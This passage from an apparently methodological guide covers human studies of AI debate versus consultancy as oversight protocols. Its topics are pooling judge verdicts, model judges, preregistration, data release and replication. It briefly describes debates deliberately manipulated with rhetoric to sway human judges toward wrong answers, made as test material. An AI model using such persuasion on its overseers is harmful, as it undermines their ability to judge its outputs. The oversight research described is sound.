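Pooling does much less for judges who are barely better than chance. At 61% accuracy, three independent votes would reach only 67%. In Carro and colleagues' pooled debate data, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time, a majority vote 62.5%, and a confidence-weighted vote 65.3%. Below 50% accuracy, voting makes things worse. If only 40% of judges see through a lie, a majority of three will be right only 35% of the time.

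Combining verdicts through discussion costs more than voting, which takes no extra time from anyone. Carro and colleagues found no benefit from discussion. Their judges read a debate, gave a verdict, and then discussed it for three to ten minutes in groups with a coordinator. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Pooling is a poor way to test whether one protocol beats another. In the running example, pooling three independent votes per question would raise accuracy from 84% to 93% for debate and from 74% to 83% for consultancy. The gap would stay at about ten points, but detecting it would take about 160 pooled verdicts per condition, or nearly 490 judgements instead of 260. A team should therefore compare protocols using individual judgements and report pooled accuracy as an estimate of what a group of overseers could achieve. One dataset can serve both purposes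 if several judges answer each question. With five judges each, 52 questions would supply the 260 judgements for one condition, although five verdicts on one question provide less information than five on different questions.

### Model judges as a cheap substitute

Model judges are much cheaper than human ones. Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgements from people and more than 75,000 from language models. At $7 each, that many human judgements would have cost over half a million dollars.

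But the models didn't respond to debate as people did. Human accuracy rose by about 16 points. Among models left with their own beliefs, only GPT-5.2 gained significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, just short of a significant drop, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also instructed the models to hold true or false beliefs about the topic, to make them more like the human judges. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved significantly but GPT-5.2 didn't, so no model gained significantly in both settings. A team that had screened its design with Claude Sonnet 4 might have dropped debate before testing it on people.

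The researchers think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The models probably knew many of the facts from training, so they had less to learn from the debates. Newer models may judge arguments better, but they also know more, which makes them even less like the people they stand in for. Hiding the source text removes this problem, and in the hidden-story study by Khan and colleagues, people and models ranked the protocols in the same order.

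Debate beat consultancy by 10 points with human judges (88% against 78%) and by 22 points with model judges (76% against 54%). A researcher who planned a human study around the 22-point gap would collect about 70 judgements per condition, but detecting the 10-point gap requires about 220. With 70, the study would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding it.

Models and people also differ in what persuades them. Khan and colleagues rated debaters by how often they persuaded model judges, on a scale like the one used for chess players. GPT-4-Turbo scored 141, Claude 2.1 scored 79 and GPT-3.5 scored −60. Human judges also found GPT-4-Turbo the most persuasive, but their results with the other two were very similar, despite the 139-point gap. Model judges were overconfident, whereas people judging debates were slightly underconfident, so a confidence cutoff chosen with models won't suit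 people.

Similar average accuracy doesn't by itself make a model a good substitute for human judges. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, model judges without personas were right 69.8% of the time after a debate, and people were right 70.1% of the time. But two judges with the same score can be wrong about different claims, and a protocol that fixes one judge's mistakes may not fix the other's. To test whether a model can replace people, researchers should have both judge the same transcripts and check whether they make the same mistakes.

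Models are more useful for deciding what to show people. Liu and colleagues had six models judge each of their 64 manipulated debates. They kept a debate if it moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it, and rewrote it otherwise. That took at least 384 verdicts. Buying them from crowdworkers would have cost about $2,700, more than the base pay for the whole human study. They then tested the manipulation on human judges.

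Other teams can divide the work in the same way. Models can look for debaters who concede, transcripts that reveal the answer, and questions people can answer without help, and they can compare dozens of prompts overnight. Because models can reject a protocol that would have helped people, it's safer to use them to find broken designs than to pick the best one. Teams can then spend the human budget on two or three versions that work properly, including at least one that the model judges didn't prefer.

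## Preregistration, reporting and data release

Few teams will pay to collect the same judgements twice, so a study is worth more if other researchers can check it and build on it. They can re-run the analysis on the original data to catch errors in the code and results that depend on one arbitrary choice. They can repeat the study with new people, using the same material and rules, to test whether the result was luck. Or they can test the conclusion with other questions, another model or another kind of judge to see how far it holds.

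If re-running the same analysis on the same data gives a different answer, someone has probably made a mistake. If repeating the study with new participants gives a different answer, the original result may have been due to chance, or the repeat may have missed a detail that nobody wrote down. A different answer in a new setting may only mean that the effect is narrower than people hoped.

### Deciding before the data arrive

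There are usually several reasonable ways to analyse a study, and they can give different results. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the p-value for debate's advantage over consultancy ranges from about 0.03 to 0.25, depending on which of three comparisons a researcher makes. Someone who sees all three results before choosing can easily justify the comparison with the smallest p-value.

Preregistration removes that temptation. Researchers deposit a written plan on a public website, which records the date. Recchia et al. and Liu et al. both used the Open Science Framework (OSF), a site for sharing research plans and data. A plan should cover at least the hypotheses, the main test, the exclusion rules and the stopping rule.

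A hypothesis should state the expected direction of the effect and the measure. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues predicted that people with the list of research questions would get more answers right, end with higher log-odds on the right answer, and improve more from start to finish. All three predictions were wrong, but the researchers had planned two-sided tests, which can detect harm that a one-sided test for benefit would miss, however large the harm.

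The plan for the main test should be detailed enough for a stranger to run it. Recchia and colleagues specified how to score an answer of exactly 50% and planned to change answers of 0% and 100%, whose log-odds are infinite, to 1% and 99%. They named a t-test as the main analysis and a mixed-effects model as the secondary one, with rules for falling back to simpler models. Naming the main analysis mattered because only the mixed-effects model showed the list doing significant harm, and without a plan the researchers could have presented that as their main result.

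Exclusion rules need exact thresholds, such as the two-minute average that the same team registered for its first study. A rule that excludes "participants who fail the attention check" is not enough unless the plan describes the check.

A stopping rule fixes when data collection ends. If researchers test the main result at four evenly spaced points and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, they will report a difference about 13% of the time when the two conditions are equal, not 5%. Researchers who want to look early can use a stricter threshold, about 0.018 at each of the four looks, which brings the overall risk of a false positive back to 5%. They can check data quality as often as they like, as long as nobody looks at which condition is ahead.

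### What honest deviation looks like

When a preregistered plan turns out to be flawed, changing it is better than following it exactly. Listing each change with the reason for it lets readers decide which ones matter.

Recchia and colleagues found a logical error in their plan for the first study. They had intended to nest judges within protocols in the model's random effects, although protocol was already in the model as the variable being tested. They corrected this and report that it made no meaningful difference to any result. Some of the planned models failed to converge, so the researchers published the planned versions alongside simpler ones.

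The researchers also changed whom they recruited. They had planned to invite people in the United Kingdom who had already taken a reasoning test and had no professional experience of law or medicine and no experience of Lojban. In a 20-person pilot with those rules, far too many people dropped out of the initial test, so the researchers opened the study to anyone in the country with a 97% approval rate and a computer. This was the plan's stated fallback, but it removed the filter for specialist knowledge. Judges' first guesses were only slightly better than chance, so few of them can have been specialists.

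Liu and colleagues give their deviations a separate appendix.

| Planned | Done | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude people who fail a comprehension or attention check | Made the comprehension check an entry test, and also excluded people reading faster than 400 words a minute | 400 is the top of the usual range for silent reading |
| $1 bonus for the right verdict | $0.50 bonus | Budget |
| Release to 20 people, then to the other 380 | Release in four stages over 14 days | More chances to catch problems with the data |
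| Test whether human and model judges differ | Left this out | Less central to the paper |
| Report odds ratios | Report shifts in percentage points | Easier to interpret |

The change from odds ratios is harmless because the underlying test is the same. The staged release is also harmless if the team checked only data quality, which was its stated purpose. The smaller bonus may have made judges a little less careful, but it applied to everyone.

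The change in exclusions matters most, because the unplanned reading-speed limit accounts for 29 of the 31 people removed. The limit is sensible and the researchers explain it, but readers should also see the main result with those 29 people included.

Dropping a registered hypothesis is usually a bad sign, because researchers may drop the ones that failed. In this case there was a good reason, though not the one the researchers give. They had used model judges to pick the manipulated debates, so the models couldn't have come out as resistant in any comparison with people.

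### Findings that nobody planned

Preregistration doesn't forbid unplanned analyses, but researchers have to label them. Some of the most interesting results in these studies are exploratory.

In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, reading the AI's arguments for both answers made judges more accurate when the AI was wrong (p < 0.001). The paper's abstract reports this finding, but it came from an unplanned analysis. The closest planned test, of whether the arguments changed how well judges told the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, showed no significant effect (p = 0.48). Before anyone relies on the accuracy finding, a follow-up study should test it as the preregistered main hypothesis.

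Liu and colleagues made an unplanned finding larger than their main one. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. This gap could come from speaking order, but it could also come from some stories being easier, because the truthful side always spoke first in two of the four detective stories and always second in the other two. Another team could find out which by running the same stories with the order reversed.

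### Studies without a public plan

Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, and Carro and colleagues mention no preregistration in their main texts. This makes some of their results harder to evaluate, though it doesn't make them wrong.

Carro and colleagues calculated a sample size in advance, but for a different test from the one behind their headline result. With a dated plan, readers would have known which of the two tests the researchers considered the main one before they saw the data.

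Khan and colleagues kept separate questions for their final test, a common safeguard in machine learning. This stops researchers from fitting the protocol to the test questions, but not from choosing among analyses afterwards. Debate beat consultancy with a p-value of 0.001 when judges read finished transcripts and 0.048 when they could take part. A different but equally reasonable analysis could raise the second p-value above 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, and the same is true of the main result of Michael and colleagues.

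Michael and colleagues would have struggled to preregister everything, because they were still designing their experimental conditions halfway through the study. A team in that position can file a dated update each time the design changes, before collecting data under the new version. Data collected after the update then count as planned, with the earlier data treated as a pilot.

### What someone else needs to repeat a study

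Apart from the data, the full instructions are the most useful thing to publish. Small differences in their wording can change what a comparison means, and a methods section rarely gives enough detail.

The appendices by Recchia and colleagues show that, in their first study, the researchers told only half of the judges about the £6 bonus. But they promised both groups that the best performers would join a pool of "super-contributors" whom they hoped to invite to more exclusive studies. So the study compared money plus status with status alone, which may be another reason the bonus had no visible effect.

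The other example is the 20-minute timer in their second study. In the first wave, people started the timer before reading the question. In the second, they started it after reading the question, the AI's answer and, if they were given one, the list of research questions. People with the list had more to read, so in the first wave they had less time left for research. That was the only wave in which they did significantly worse. The researchers mention the timer among several changes between the waves, and nobody can say which change mattered, but a reader without the instructions couldn't have known that the timer might explain the result.

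Besides the instructions, another team needs:

- Pictures of every screen in order, with notes on anything a picture can't show, such as countdowns or how many attempts people get at a check.
- The pay people actually received, including bonuses, and the median time they took.
- The recruitment filters and a description of who came. Liu and colleagues asked only for fluent English and a 100% approval rate, and got people from 35 countries, including 50 from the United Kingdom, 49 from South Africa and 44 from Egypt. A repeat that recruited only Americans would be a different study.
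- The number of people who started, finished and stayed in the analysis, for each condition.
- The questions, the official answers and every transcript that judges saw.
- The prompts, the exact model version and its settings.
- One row of data for each judgement, including the excluded ones.

Counts for each condition let readers look for uneven exclusions. Liu and colleagues planned 80 judgements of unaltered debates and 320 of manipulated ones, and ended with 72 and 297. If the assignment went to plan, they lost 10% of the unaltered group and 7% of the manipulated one, which is too small a difference to worry about. Their counts don't break the manipulated group down by type of rhetoric, so readers can't check whether padding led to more exclusions.

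Each row should have a code for the judge, a code for the question, the condition, the position in the session, the probabilities before and after help, the time taken, and a column showing whether the researchers excluded the row and why. With the two codes, anyone planning a new study can estimate the clustering by judge and by question.

The table below covers the plans and materials that the papers describe.

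| Study | Public plan | Described as public | Can new people judge the same material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Yes | Full instructions | No, judges chatted with a live model |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | Yes | Full instructions | Yes, every judge saw the same prewritten answers |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | All 68 debates, code, anonymised responses, questionnaire | Yes |
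| Michael and colleagues | None mentioned | Code for the debate platform, and a dataset | Only as finished transcripts |
| Khan and colleagues | None mentioned | Code | Yes for the fixed transcripts, no for the interactive ones |
| Carro and colleagues | None mentioned | Data and code | Yes for the debates, no for the consultancies |

### When the model is gone

A study in which judges talk to a live model depends on a product that its maker can withdraw. The first study by Recchia and colleagues used a dated version of GPT-3.5, and once OpenAI stops offering that version, nobody can repeat the study, even with complete instructions. A newer model would answer more questions correctly and make different mistakes, so a team using one would be testing the conclusion in a new setting.

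Exactly repeating a study is difficult even while the model is available, because the model's answers vary between conversations. A second team using the same model would get a different mix of errors.

Liu and colleagues published their final debates because nobody can regenerate a language model's outputs exactly. If new participants read the same 68 debates in ten years, any difference in their verdicts will come from the people or the procedure. Other researchers can also use the debates for experiments the original team didn't think of, such as giving them to lawyers.

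Researchers who need live conversation can save every conversation in full, so that new judges can read them and give verdicts. These judges can't ask their own questions, so their task is different. Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between live consultancies and ones that people only read. This is encouraging, but it comes from one task with trained judges.

Another option is to use an open model, whose files anyone can download and keep, so other researchers can be sure of running it again. Carro and colleagues included three open models among their model judges, alongside commercial ones. But the open models were the weakest in that study, and a weak adviser may be a poor stand-in for the systems that people will have to oversee.

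### Reading a repeat

A repeat can fail to reach significance even when the original finding is true. If the true effect is exactly as large as the measured one, the chance that a repeat of the same size will be significant in the same direction is roughly

Φ(z − 1.96)

where z is the measured effect divided by its standard error, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value.

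| Finding | p-value | Chance that a same-size repeat is significant |
|---|---|---|
| Debate beats consultancy, Michael and colleagues | 0.0487 | 50% |
| Debate beats consultancy, interactive, Khan and colleagues | 0.048 | 51% |
| Manipulative rhetoric sways judges, Liu and colleagues | 0.002 | 86% |
| Debate beats consultancy, fixed transcripts, Khan and colleagues | 0.001 | 91% |

These figures are optimistic, since the measured effects are probably too large.

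It's therefore better to compare the size of the two effects than to ask whether both are significant. If a same-size repeat of the study by Michael and colleagues found a gap of four points, the result wouldn't be significant, but it also wouldn't contradict the original gap of ten points, because the difference between the two gaps would be less than one standard error.

### Attempts so far

The closest thing to a direct replication in this field came, unusually, from the original team. Bowman and colleagues collected a second round of data with a better model, and later gave both sets to Recchia and colleagues. Each set has about 400 assisted judgements on exam questions and about 400 on stories. In both rounds, longer conversations were associated with wrong answers on the exam questions but not on the stories, so the pattern is unlikely to be luck.

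That reanalysis required counting the messages, which was possible only because Bowman and colleagues had kept the conversations as well as the verdicts.

The first study by Recchia and colleagues then tested the original conclusion that people with a model beat both people alone and the model alone. It didn't hold, as judges were right 71% of the time and the model 75% (p = 0.007). But the new study used different questions, another model, two options instead of four, and crowdworkers who answered four questions each, whereas the earlier workers had answered a hundred. The researchers suggest that the earlier workers knew things the model didn't. This is plausible, but any of the other changes could have contributed. A team that wants to know why a result doesn't hold in a new setting should first repeat the original design and then change one thing at a time.

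Debate's advantage over consultancy has replicated better on one kind of task. Michael et al. and Khan et al. both found a ten-point gap, with different debaters and judges. But both studies used the same collection of stories, so their agreement doesn't show that the gap would be the same on other subjects.

### Protecting the judges

Publishing one row for each judgement can reveal participants' identities. Removing names and platform IDs is necessary but often not enough. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 11 of the 35 countries had only one participant. A file that listed country, age group and profession beside each verdict could identify those participants to anyone who knew they had taken part. The researchers avoid this by publishing country data only as totals.

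Participants in small expert or student groups are harder to keep anonymous. Colleagues could probably identify the student of Jewish legal argument in the study by Michael et al., so publishing each judge's accuracy would reveal that student's. Researchers can describe such a group in broader terms, or share the detailed data only with people who agree not to identify anyone.

Free text is risky to release because judges may mention their job, health or family while explaining a verdict, so someone should read every explanation first. Screen recordings are riskier, even when converted to text. Recchia and colleagues tried to convert theirs into written logs of each event, web address and piece of visible text, but such logs would still include any private messages on the screen.

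Judges' words can also be used as training data. Michael and colleagues released their dataset for training models, and Recchia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 72 research records from their two best performers. Recchia and colleagues had told participants in their first study that an AI would try to imitate their strategies. Researchers who may want to train models on participants' words should ask for permission in the consent form, together with permission to publish, because it's hard to find hundreds of crowdworkers again a year later.
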